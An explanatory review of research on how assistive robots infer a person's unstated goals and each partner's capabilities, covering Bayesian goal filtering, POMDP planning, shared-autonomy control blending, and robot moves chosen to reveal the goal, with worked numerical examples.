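# How a robot helper learns a person's unstated goal, and how each learns what the other can do

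## The task: helping a person whose goal and abilities are unknown

Human-robot collaboration is the branch of robotics concerned with people and robots working on the same task. Much of it deals with assistance, where a robot helps a person reach her own goal. To help well, the robot needs to estimate what she wants, what she can do herself, and what she expects it to do. The last two determine how they should split the work. Often nobody tells the robot any of this in advance, so it has to figure it out while helping.

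*Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a shopping task. A person and a Fetch robot, which has wheels and one arm, fill a single basket from a table of yellow cups, green cups, sweets and bottles of a corrosive cleaning agent. Only the person has seen the shopping list for the round, and she cannot tell the robot what is on it. They alternate for six turns each, starting with the robot, and on each turn the player either tries to pick up one item or does nothing. Each of the eight possible lists has eight or nine items, so the person cannot complete one alone. She earns a bonus of one dollar for completing the list, and fifty cents if the basket ends up with more than the list required.

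The two partners succeed at different rates:

| | Yellow cup | Sweets | Cleaning agent | Green cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Robot | 80% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Half of the yellow cups are faulty, with marks that show only under ultraviolet light, so the person gets a good one half the time. Lee and colleagues call this kind of percentage a capability, meaning the probability that an agent succeeds at an action it attempts. At the start, each partner knows its own row of the table but not the other's. The list changes each round but the capabilities stay the same, so what the partners learn about each other in one round remains useful in the next.

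The lists leave little room for a wrong guess. One asks for a yellow cup, a sweet, a green cup and six bottles of cleaning agent. Only the robot can lift the cleaning agent, and it has exactly six steps. To complete the list, it must use every step to add a bottle, including the first, which it takes before the person has done anything. Another list asks for seven yellow cups and one sweet, so the same first step would put an unwanted bottle in the basket.

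### Why a goal goes unstated

The rules of the shopping task require the person to stay silent. Outside the laboratory, the most obvious reason for a person's silence is speech impairment. *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)*, a clinical guide from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, estimates that about 5 million Americans and 97 million people worldwide may benefit from aids that supplement or replace speech. People may need these aids because of conditions such as stroke, cerebral palsy and the nerve disease ALS, or because they have a breathing tube in intensive care.

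Voice control does not reliably help these people. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on recordings of people with dysarthria, a disorder in which nerve damage disrupts control of the speech muscles. The leading services got only 1 or 2% of words wrong in mild cases, but every service got more than 51% wrong in severe cases. The services included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, so the error rate for severe cases may have fallen. Training a recogniser on one speaker is another option, but it takes a lot of work. In *Case Report*, a clinical team made 1,120 recordings of a 34-year-old stroke survivor saying 13 words. The resulting recogniser identified 72.65% of her words correctly, compared with 56.75% for rehabilitation professionals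 who knew her, but 13 words would cover little of what a person needs to say in a day at home.

A person who can speak may still have her hands or attention occupied. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) discusses robots that feed people who cannot feed themselves. If the diner must press a button or make a facial gesture for every bite, she must divide her attention between the robot and the conversation at the table. One system described in the paper instead times the next bite using glasses with motion and vibration sensors that detect chewing, talking and head movement.

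Some goals are also too detailed to spell out. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tells a robot that she wants oatmeal for breakfast, but not whether to use milk or water, which toppings to prepare, or in what order to do things. The robot could ask about each point, or she could dictate every step, but either would take some of the effort that the robot was supposed to save her.

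### What language leaves out

Robots now follow spoken instructions far better than they did in 2020. *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026) reviews the field and notes that large language models extract more of what a sentence implies than earlier systems could. The oatmeal problem remains because the missing detail was never in the sentence. *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) describes a nurse who asks a robot to deliver medication to one patient and make sure another gets dinner, without indicating whether the order matters to her.

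People leave more out of their instructions as tasks involve more steps. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 participants demonstrations of 15 tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. Instructions grew from 9.1 words for a single manipulation to only 15.8 words for three or more, while the share of required actions, objects and destinations that people named directly fell from 0.89 to 0.27.

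Xu and Wu then tested vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, on 120 simulated tasks. The best of three models succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instruction spelled out every action, object and destination, and 22.8% when it stated only the result the person wanted. Success was low even with full instructions, so much of the failure comes from weak manipulation skills. The drop of about 15 percentage points is due to the unstated content. The robots had only the instruction and the scene to work from, and did not watch a person at work to infer her goal.

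Even if the robot understood a shopping list perfectly, it would learn only the person's goal. It could hear "five bottles of cleaning agent" and still not know that she cannot lift them, or that she expects the robot to fetch the sweets.

### Three beliefs and how each can be wrong

Lee and colleagues use three Greek letters for what the robot has to estimate. The goal, θ (theta), is what the person is trying to achieve in the current round, which here means which of the eight lists she holds. The human capability belief, ψ (psi), is the robot's estimate of what she can do. The robot capability belief, φ (phi), is the robot's estimate of what she thinks the robot can do. The robot has its own success rates stored, so it needs φ only because her estimates of those rates may differ from them.

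A robot that is wrong about the goal wastes steps and puts unwanted items in the basket, and the person may not notice the mistake. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person steers a robot arm with some automatic assistance. If the robot misreads her target, she cannot tell until the arm has moved well off course, and correcting it then takes a lot of steering. If the robot guesses correctly but she cannot see that it has, she wastes effort steering an arm that could finish by itself.

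If ψ is too high, the robot leaves the person work that she cannot do. Lee and colleagues' robot starts by assuming that she can pick up everything, and until experience corrects this assumption, it may wait for her to take the cleaning agent. If ψ is too low, the robot spends steps on green cups that she could have picked up without fail. A mistaken ψ also makes the robot misjudge her goal, because it will assume that she does not want an item she never reaches for.

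Two separate errors are possible with φ. The person may misjudge what the robot can do, or the robot may misjudge what she believes it can do. Suppose she wrongly believes the robot can pick up sweets. She leaves them to the robot, and they never reach the basket. If the robot's program wrongly assumes she already knows it can't pick them up, the robot has no reason to show her.

The standard vocabulary for a person's misjudgment of a machine comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and colleagues tie trust more closely to action, defining it as a summary of a person's experience with the robot that determines whether she is willing to rely on it. Both definitions separate trust from reliance, which is a behavior. *Measuring and mitigating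 overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people also rely on machines to save time or reduce their workload, so reliance does not always reflect trust. Lee and See define calibration as the match between trust and what the machine can do. Lee and colleagues also use the word for beliefs about goals and capabilities, where calibrating a belief means bringing it into line with the facts.

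People have often trusted automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe Airbus A320 pilots who trusted the autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed the plane, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours on a broken navigation system before running aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged a fire alarm with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed a mobile robot guide, although half had watched it navigate badly minutes earlier.

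Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, observe that overestimating a robot can lead to physical contact the person did not expect, while underestimating it leaves useful abilities unused. Underestimation also tends to persist, because someone who expects little of a robot gives it little to do and so doesn't see evidence that would change her mind. In the shopping task, such a person might keep trying to get yellow cups herself, with a 50% success rate, instead of leaving them to a robot that succeeds 80% of the time.

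### Beliefs as probabilities

In this research, a robot's belief is a set of numbers in its program. Its belief about the goal consists of a probability for each of the eight candidate lists, and these add up to one. Before the person moves, each list has a probability of one in eight.

Bayes' rule tells the program how to change these numbers after it observes an action *a*:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) × P(θ′)

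P(θ) is the probability of a goal before the observation, and P(a | θ) is the probability that a person with that goal would act this way. The denominator sums over all candidate goals so that the updated probabilities add up to one. The update raises the probability of goals that made the action likely and lowers the probability of the others.

Suppose the robot has narrowed the person's list to two of those in the study and gives each a probability of 50%. The first has seven yellow cups and a sweet. The second has one yellow cup, three sweets and five bottles of cleaning agent. If the person is equally likely to reach for any item on her list, the probability that she reaches for a yellow cup is 7/8 under the first list and 1/9 under the second. When she does reach for one, the probability of the second list falls, by Bayes' rule, from 50% to about 11%.

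But she cannot lift the cleaning agent. If the second list is correct, she has only four items to choose from, and the probability that she picks a yellow cup is 1/4. A robot with the correct ψ would put the second list at 22%, twice as high as with the wrong ψ. If she had reached for a sweet instead, the second list would have risen to 73% with the wrong ψ and 86% with the correct one. In both cases, a robot that overestimates her abilities gives too low a probability to the list full of cleaning agent, where she most needs its help.

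### From beliefs to actions

Turning beliefs into actions requires a model of decisions, and the basic one is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function R that scores states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the shopping task, the state is the contents of the basket. When the robot tries for a yellow cup, the basket gains a good yellow cup with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays the same. The reward measures how closely the basket matches the list. Solving an MDP means finding a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, with the highest expected value of Σ γᵗR(sₜ), the discounted sum of rewards over time.

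An MDP assumes that the agent can see the whole state. The robot can see the basket but not the list on which the reward depends. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles this by adding a set of observations and the probability of each observation given the true state. The agent keeps a belief over the possible states, updates it with Bayes' rule, and follows a policy that assigns an action to each belief. An action can then be worth taking for the information it provides, even if it adds nothing to the basket. Exact solutions are generally infeasible to compute, so planners approximate them. Lee and colleagues' model, the Trust-Intent-Capability-Calibration POMDP (TICC-POMDP), includes θ, ψ and φ in the hidden state.

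To apply Bayes' rule, the program needs P(a | θ), the probability that a person with goal θ takes action a. It can use the decision model to predict this by calculating how much each action is worth to the person under that goal's reward function and expecting her to favour the better ones. Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, inferring a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Each list in the shopping task corresponds to one reward function, so finding the list that best explains the person's moves is a small example of inverse reinforcement learning.

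A person's behaviour is usually consistent with more than one reward function, so many versions of the method narrow the options by assuming that the person acts to get the most reward. That assumption fails in the shopping task when the shopper is wrong about what the robot can do. If she mistakenly believes that it can pick up sweets, she may sensibly leave them for it, even though her list is full of them. A robot that assumes she is well informed will then conclude that she does not want sweets.

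### Two lines of research that meet here

Work on inferring goals developed largely within shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot and the robot helps. A common approach compares the person's first movements with a set of possible targets. The survey *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes systems that treat the problem as a POMDP in which the person's control inputs are the observations. Newer systems also use general knowledge about scenes and tasks. *Casper* (2025) uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to guess what the user is steering toward, and takes over once its predictions agree and the user confirms. Tests have also broadened. In *MindHelper* (2026), a robot must infer an unstated goal from cues such as a person searching for an object or repeatedly failing at an action.

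Research on trust in automation began with cockpits, ships and control rooms, where the machine's purpose was clear and researchers asked how far people would rely on it. Studies of trust in robots often make the robot's purpose clear too. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people assemble puzzles with a robot whose failures were planned, and found that trust depended on earlier failures as well as the current one. The robot always placed four of the seven pieces and the person placed the other three, so neither had to work out the other's goal or how to divide the work.

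In the shopping task, a single action can provide evidence about both the goal and what each partner can do. When the robot lifts a bottle of cleaning agent, it makes progress on the shopping list if the bottle is on it, and shows the person an ability she may not have known it had. If she passes over the bottles, they may not be on her list, she may be unable to lift them, or she may expect the robot to get them. Lee and colleagues found little earlier work that modelled the person's capabilities. Their planner considers all three explanations, and it earned higher rewards with human partners than a planner that inferred only the goal.

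## Inferring the goal from the person's actions

Suppose for now that the robot knows what the person can do, so her actions are evidence only about what she wants. The usual way to infer her goal is a Bayes filter, which needs a finite list of possible goals and updates the probability of each with Bayes' rule after every action. The prior is the probability of a goal before the action, the likelihood is the probability of the action given that goal, and the posterior is the updated probability of the goal. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next action.

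In an invented example, a person is about to make oatmeal, a parfait or a salad, and each goal has a prior probability of one in three. She first takes oats, which go into both the oatmeal and the parfait, so this action has a likelihood of 0.4 under each of those goals and 0.05 under salad. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.133, 0.133 and 0.017, and dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. She then takes sugar, which only the parfait needs, so the parfait becomes the most likely goal.

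| | Oatmeal | Parfait | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of taking oats | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Belief after oats | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Likelihood of taking sugar | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Belief after sugar | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Salad keeps a small likelihood throughout because people do unexpected things. If that likelihood were ever zero, the probability of salad would drop to zero and no later action could raise it.

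A robot can estimate the likelihoods by listing different ways to reach each goal. Ghose and colleagues give a robot that cooks with a partner a "policy bank" for each dish. Each policy is a sensible order for the steps, and the robot averages over the policies. If half of the parfait policies take sugar next, the likelihood that a person making a parfait takes sugar next is 0.5.

### How much one action should count

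The other common source of likelihoods is a model of the person as noisily rational, meaning that she chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always the best:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β × Q(s, a, θ)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′, θ))

Q(s, a, θ) is the value of action a in state s to someone with goal θ, and the sum covers all the actions she could take. The number β sets how closely her choices follow those values. Suppose she has two options, worth 1 and 0 under her goal. With β at 0, she picks the better one half the time, as if at random. She picks it 73% of the time with β at 1 and 95% of the time with β at 3.

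A higher β therefore makes the robot draw stronger conclusions from each action. If a second goal reverses the two values and both goals start out equally likely, one action raises the robot's belief in the goal that the action favours to 73% when β is 1 and to 95% when β is 3. The higher β lets the robot learn a careful person's goal from fewer actions, but a single slip would leave it 95% sure of the wrong goal.

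Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, apply the same model to whole movements of a robot arm. They use costs in place of values, so a person is more likely to steer along a path with a lower cost for her goal. They note that earlier systems typically fixed β at 1, regardless of the person or task.

### Turning a belief into help

In shared autonomy, the actions the robot observes are often joystick movements. In a feeding experiment from *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), the joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so users had to switch between three modes to position a fork. A robot arm that worked out which bite they wanted could do much of the positioning for them.

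Many systems help by blending the person's command with the robot's. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, use the standard formula:

u = (1 − α) × u_h + α × u_r

Here u_h is the person's command, u_r is the command that would move the arm toward the robot's best guess of the target, and α is the robot's share of control. The system scores each object by how directly the joystick movement points toward it and how close the hand already is, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. This score is a simpler substitute for a posterior. The value of α rises with the highest score, up to a limit of 0.8, so the person can still pull the arm away from a wrong target.

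Some people want less help. Three of the 18 participants in Belsare and colleagues' study preferred the plain joystick in all three tasks, even though in one task a competing system knew the position of every object. In an earlier study, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), users finished faster and steered less with more active assistance but gave it mixed ratings, citing a trade-off between speed and control.

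Javdani, Admoni and colleagues point out that blending also has a technical weakness, because it combines two decisions without checking the result. If the person steers left around a glass and the robot steers right, the average of the two may hit the glass.

Sometimes a robot should hold back even when it knows the goal. In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the user says aloud what she wants, and a vision-language-action model moves the arm. Such models often identify the right object but fumble the grasp, so the robot makes the large reaching movements alone and returns control to the user just before the gripper closes or opens. It hands over when a detector on the wrist camera recognises that contact is near and the model is also about to close or open the gripper. Requiring both signals keeps the robot from stopping at every object the hand passes. The user is alerted by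 a message on the screen and a vibration in the joystick, and she can also take over at any other time by moving the joystick.

### Goals that begin the same way

The oats in the example left oatmeal and parfait equally likely. Any other action that is equally likely under both goals would also fail to distinguish them, so a robot that only watches may have to wait a long time to learn which one the person wants. Pancakes and muffins both start with mixing batter, and Ghose and colleagues argue that passive observation is unreliable in such cases. Joystick input can also be ambiguous in a cluttered scene, where one push may point toward several objects.

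A robot that helps only once it is confident of a single goal can spend most of the task waiting. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues tested such a method. In the feeding task, it took an average of 29.4 seconds to first reach its confidence threshold and provided help only 31% of the time.

Their alternative treats the goal as the hidden state of a POMDP and picks the action with the lowest expected cost across all goals:

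a* = argmin Σ b(θ) × C(s, a, θ)

Here b(θ) is the probability the robot currently assigns to goal θ, and C(s, a, θ) is the cost of taking action a now and then finishing the task as well as possible for that goal. This approximation, known as hindsight optimisation or QMDP, assumes the robot will know the goal after the next step. It is quick to compute, but a robot using it never chooses an action in order to learn the goal.

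The formula shows when a robot that is unsure of the goal can still help. If two bites of food lie ahead of the fork, moving forward helps with either, even if the robot thinks each is 50% likely to be the goal. If the fork is midway between them, moving toward one means moving away from the other, so the robot should leave the steering to the person. In the feeding study, the arm turned the fork the right way up for eating and moved it toward all the bites at once. Users preferred this to the confident-guess method and reached their goals faster, with less joystick input. In a simpler grasping task, they were also faster but showed no clear preference.

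In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to simulated homes with hundreds of possible household goals. A neural network proposes 20 goals, and a planner works out how a person would pursue each one. If the person's next action is not in the plan for a goal, the robot discards that goal. For each step it could take to help, the robot then weighs the time the person would save and the share of remaining goals whose plans include that step against its own effort and any disturbance to the room.

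The robot waits at first, then chooses jobs that are useful under many possible goals. For example, after a person picks up two forks, the robot is fairly sure that she also needs two plates, but unsure whether they belong on the dining table or the coffee table, so it hands her the plates and lets her put them down. It returns anything it fetched that turns out to be unnecessary. This helper saved more time than one that acted on the single most likely goal, both with a simulated partner and with ten people who played the partner on a computer.

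The robot can also act so that the person soon reaches a critical decision point, where different goals call for different next moves.

### A goal missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list, even when none of them is right. Suppose the robot's list has only a green cup and a purple cup, but the person is steering toward a red one. Her movement is unlikely under either goal, with a probability of 0.001 for green and 0.00001 for purple. If the two goals started out equally likely, the posterior for green is still 99%, because her movement is a hundred times more likely under green than under purple.

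Zurek and colleagues found this effect with a simulated robot arm. As the user moved straight toward an unlisted goal, the belief in one of the listed goals quickly rose to nearly 1. A robot that set its share of control by that belief would have taken over completely and gone to the wrong place.

Their remedy is to estimate β from the movement instead of fixing it. For each goal, the robot calculates how much more costly the person's path is than the best path to that goal, and uses

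β̂ = t × k / (2 × extra cost)

where t is the number of steps so far and k is the number of dimensions in the arm's commands. After ten steps in three dimensions, an extra cost of 3 gives a β̂ of 5, while an extra cost of 30 gives 0.5. A low β̂ for every goal means that even the best guess explains her movement badly. The person's share of control is 1/β̂, with a maximum of 1, so she would keep 20% in the first case and everything in the second. When no listed goal fits, the robot can ask her for a few demonstrations, learn a cost function from them by inverse reinforcement learning, and add the new goal to its list.

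Belsare and colleagues (2025) measured how unpleasant this problem is for users when it is left uncorrected. They placed a target behind and between two other objects and gave a standard shared-control system only the positions of those two. The arm kept pulling users toward the wrong objects, and one user said it was "stuck in an infinite loop". Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 2.1 with this system and 4.3 with the joystick alone. Average frustration was 5.3 with the system and 1.6 with the joystick. Nobody preferred the assistance. Users could finish only because the robot's share of control was limited to 0.8.

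Their own system uses a camera on the robot's wrist to find candidate goals. An object detector counts the objects, an algorithm groups the camera's depth measurements into that many clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a possible target. On the same task, trust was 5.1 and frustration was 2.1. The method solves the problem for objects that the camera can see. The robot still cannot determine whether the person wants to lift a bottle, open it or push it aside. In the study, the researchers also specified where objects could go.

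### A goal that changes midway

A filter that assumes a fixed goal is slow to adjust when the person changes her mind. In the kitchen example, the robot's belief in parfait was 90% after the sugar. Suppose she now switches to salad and takes lettuce, which has a likelihood of 0.5 if the goal is salad and 0.02 if it is either of the other two. The belief in salad rises only to 22%, and parfait remains the most likely goal at 71%. The longer she has worked toward the old goal, the more new evidence the filter needs before it favors the new one.

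The standard remedy is to allow for a possible change of goal before each update. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses κ (kappa) for the probability that the person keeps her goal until the next update, and divides the remaining probability equally among the other goals. With κ at 0.9, the belief in parfait falls from 90% to 81% before she reaches for anything, and the belief in salad rises from 1% to 6%. When she reaches for the lettuce, the belief in salad rises to 61%. The drawback is that if the person never changes her mind, the robot is always a little less certain than it could be.

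This filter treats all the old evidence alike, though some of it may still be relevant. Someone who chops vegetables for a stew and then decides to make a salad can still use the vegetables. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that detects the switch and works out which earlier actions are relevant to the new goal.

The robot keeps up to three sets of the person's past actions, where the actions in each set could all belong to one goal. Whenever she acts, it adds the new action to every set and checks the sets against a bank of known ways to make each dish. As long as one set still fits some dish, the robot assumes that she is pursuing the same goal. If none fits, it concludes that she has switched goals. It then searches her history for sets that fit with her latest action, first dropping the actions that appear in the fewest recipes. For example,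 it would drop adding pasta before fetching a bowl, because the bowl is more likely to remain useful. Finally, it looks three moves ahead and chooses an action that would help with many of the goals still possible.

The researchers tested this in a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes. There are 870 ways to switch from one recipe to another, and they ran each three times. One simulated person never changed goals, another switched once and made no mistakes, and a third switched once and made a mistake on 10% of steps. Without mistakes, the two recipes together took 28.7 steps on average. The main competing method was a recursive Bayesian filter from 2018 that allows for changing goals but relies on the latest action.

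When the person's goal stayed fixed, the new method and the Bayesian filter both made their last wrong guess around the middle of the task. When the person switched goals, the new method identified the new goal sooner than the filter, stopped making wrong guesses earlier and wasted fewer steps. Two other methods that assume a fixed goal did poorly after a switch. Each robot move took two to five seconds to compute on a high-end graphics card.

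Ghose and colleagues also ran both methods on a real robot, with one of the researchers as its partner. The researcher began making a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait. The clue to the switch was that the researcher put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. With the new method, the robot detected the change at once and fetched oatmeal and fruit, while the Bayesian filter had trouble detecting it until the final step.

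Most of the evidence comes from simulated cooks, since a single demonstration by a member of the team shows little about how other people change their minds. The method depends on a complete list of goals, strict turn-taking and actions that nobody repeats. It detects a change of goal only when no single goal can explain the recent actions, so it may miss a switch between two similar dishes for several steps.

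### When nobody can write the list

At home, a person has too many possible goals to list in advance, and they change as the person works. Since 2025, researchers have turned to vision-language models and large language models to suggest candidate goals, because these models contain general knowledge of what people do with objects. If someone moves a jar of pasta past a laptop toward a cooking pot, she presumably wants to cook, even if the laptop is closer.

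*Casper* uses one model to list plausible combinations of a skill and an object, and several copies of a second model to choose among them based on recent images and the gripper's movement. The robot offers help only if enough copies agree, and it made more false predictions without this rule. Accuracy improved as the robot watched for longer, but little after about 100 time steps.

Thirteen people used the system for tasks such as stocking a shelf and getting through a door. They succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% when steering without help. With help from a Bayesian filter that judged goals by their distance from the gripper, they succeeded only 45.0% of the time, which was worse than with no help. In a separate test of the inference, methods of this kind predicted that a user wanted to pour pasta into a box of sweetener, because the gripper had moved closer to it. They failed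 because their likelihood used distance and ignored what the objects are for. Bayes' rule would work just as well with a better likelihood.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines proposals from a language model with Bayesian updating. Its method is a particle filter, which represents a belief as a set of weighted guesses, called particles, and can replace them over time. Here each particle is a possible goal, such as "open the oven". Once the oven is open, the language model may add "put food in the oven" and drop goals that no longer make sense.

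The language model receives a written description of the scene and a list of the goals that the user has completed or rejected. Many parallel calls each propose a goal, and the program groups proposals that mean the same thing. It stops when the estimated coverage reaches 0.95:

coverage = 1 − (goals proposed exactly once) / (all proposals)

Of 40 proposals, for example, no more than two could be goals proposed only once. The program discards those goals and gives each remaining one a starting weight proportional to how often the model proposed it. The program therefore keeps more goals when the scene suggests more of them.

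The robot then updates the weights from the person's joystick movements, using a likelihood proportional to exp(β × (similarity + 1)). Similarity is 1 if the person steers exactly as the robot would for that goal, 0 if she steers at right angles to that, and −1 if she steers in the opposite direction. Each weight is capped at 0.95 to prevent overconfidence in one goal. The robot helps only when one goal has a weight above 0.8, and its share of control, α, is then only 0.1. If her movement has negative similarity for every goal, the robot gives no help, and the language model takes that into account in its next proposals.

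Another program written by the language model turns the chosen goal into arm movements. When the user corrects the arm or does the task herself, the system records the path and uses it to improve that program.

Twelve participants tried Fu and colleagues' method on tabletop tasks in three scenes, with a limit of 90 seconds per task. They also used a plain joystick, *Casper*, and SAPS, a system that uses a vision-language-action model to steer toward a goal the user states. The researchers had prepared the assisted systems for the tasks in the first two scenes, but not in the third. In the first two, Fu and colleagues' method succeeded more often and took less total time than *Casper* or SAPS. In the third, users of the method had to steer through the whole task on the first attempt because the robot had no relevant skills, but by the third attempt they succeeded every time. SAPS succeeded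 about 67% of the time in that scene.

Success rates and completion times were similar to those with the plain joystick, but users spent less time steering, and 11 of the 12 ranked the method first. Their comments on the alternatives suggest that poor timing and excessive force annoy people as much as wrong guesses do. They complained that *Casper* kept interrupting with wrong predictions, and that SAPS often resisted their commands even though they had told it the goal. All the participants came from a university campus, and those in the *Casper* study were able-bodied, so neither result shows how well such arms would serve people with limited movement.

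Both systems express a goal as an action and an object. Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *I See What You Want*, argue that this misses what the person means to do next. Someone who grasps an apple may want it on a plate, in a basket or in another person's hand. They trained a vision-language model on 5,500 recordings of robots at work to describe both the current action and the larger purpose in free text, without a list of options. Its descriptions of the purpose scored 0.82 for similarity to the correct ones, where 1 means identical in meaning. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.55 and GPT-4o scored 0.47, both without this training. For actions and purposes whose descriptions were not in the training data, the trained model's score fell to 0.72.

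In five tasks with a real arm, the user started the movement, approved the model's description and let the robot finish. This reduced steering time by 39.8% compared with using GPT-5.6 Luna for the prediction, and by 34.6% compared with GPT-4o. Approval was necessary because the model, unlike a Bayes filter, gives a single answer without a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be right.

Seeing more of the person's current movement also raised the model's accuracy only from 0.78, at the first image of an action, to 0.85, when the action was almost complete. Most of what it predicted therefore came from the scene and the steps already done. That works when the scene suggests one obvious purpose, but when a plate and a basket are both near the apple, the robot may have to wait for the person's next move.

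## Robot actions that make the goal easier to infer

A robot that only watches has to wait longer for a revealing move when the possible goals share more steps. Ghose and colleagues trained a neural network on 10,000 valid action sequences for each of 30 recipes. It identified the right recipe for only 83.86% of new sequences, because many recipes share steps.

A robot that takes part in the task can infer the person's goal sooner. Its moves change what is left for her to do, so it can create a situation in which her next move helps reveal her goal. The person can also help by choosing moves that make her goal clear.

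### Critical decision points

Suppose a person and a robot are gathering ingredients that would suit either a salad or a stew. If the robot starts filling the salad bowl, it is guessing that the person wants salad. If it instead fetches the last ingredient that both dishes use, the person's next step is to add kale to either the salad bowl or the stew pan, and her choice shows the robot which dish she is making. Ghose and colleagues call such a situation a critical decision point.

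To find these points, the robot predicts the person's next action under each goal by averaging over the policy bank for that goal. It then adds up how much the predictions disagree:

M(s, H) = Σ D(π̄ᵢ, π̄ⱼ), summed over every pair of goals i and j

Here s is the current situation, H is the history of actions so far, and π̄ᵢ is the set of probabilities for her next action if her goal is i. D is a distance between two such sets, such as the total variation distance, which is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common.

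Two salads and two stews make six pairs of recipes. If all four recipes have the same next step, M is 0. If both salads need kale in the bowl and both stews need it in the pan, four of the six pairs disagree completely and M is 4. Her next move will then show whether she wants a salad or a stew, but not which one. If each recipe needs a different step, M is 6 and one move reveals the recipe. A situation is a critical decision point when M is above a threshold the designers choose.

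M measures how much the goals differ in what they require next. It gives every pair of goals the same weight, even pairs that include a goal the robot has almost ruled out.

### Choosing the robot's next move

The robot searches for these situations with a tree of possible futures. Starting from the actions so far, it considers its own next moves, the person's likely replies, and so on to a depth of four. At each turn it follows only the five most likely actions, which gives up to 5⁴ = 625 futures. It scores them all and makes the first move on the best path. After the person responds, it updates its belief with a Bayes filter and builds a new tree.

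The first of the score's two considerations is generality, or how often the policies in the bank contain the same sequence of actions. Fetching a spoon suits many more recipes than pouring a particular ingredient into a particular container. A general action is likely to be useful even if the robot's guess is wrong. It also brings the person to the distinctive steps sooner, because actions cannot be repeated in this task and each shared step the robot takes is one she no longer has to do.

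Second, the robot considers how much possible future actions would reveal about the goal. In the cooking task, it compares the goal probabilities implied by the actions so far with those implied by the imagined future actions, and looks for a large difference.

The robot chooses the future with the lowest cost, so anything desirable has to lower the cost:

cost = −(λ₁ × generality) − (λ₂ × disagreement)

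The weights λ₁ and λ₂ were 1 and 10. Ghose and colleagues print the formula with plus signs, which, taken literally, would send the robot away from both general actions and critical decision points. They label the second term "dissimilarity" but calculate it as cosine similarity, which falls as the two sets of probabilities move apart, so minimising it favours disagreement between them.

The same group's method for changing goals gives the signs explicitly. Ghose and colleagues set the cost of each robot move to minus the number of plausible goals it helps. Fetching a spoon that is useful for 12 recipes has a cost of −12, and fetching a tomato that is useful for three has a cost of −3, so the robot fetches the spoon. Only the robot's moves count toward the total. If the person's moves counted too, the robot would favour plans in which she also took general steps, which would reveal little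 about her goal.

In one example from the 2026 paper, the person's most likely goals are parfait and oatmeal. The robot fetches a spoon, which both need. The person's next step is to get either sugar for a parfait or salt for oatmeal. She gets sugar, so the robot fetches a glass for the parfait.

### Results in a simulated kitchen

Ghose and colleagues tested the method with simulated cooks making 30 recipes. They ran each recipe three times and compared four ways of choosing the robot's actions. The recipes took 18.7 steps on average with no wasted moves, and a robot that was wrong every time could double that number.

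| Method | What the robot looks for | Average extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points, with history | General actions that lead to revealing situations | 0.70 |
| Information-gain maximisation | The largest expected drop in uncertainty | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, without history | Revealing situations, judged without past actions | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation | Actions that suit the most likely goal | 11.0 |

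With the full method, the robot usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle. Both came earlier than with any of the alternatives.

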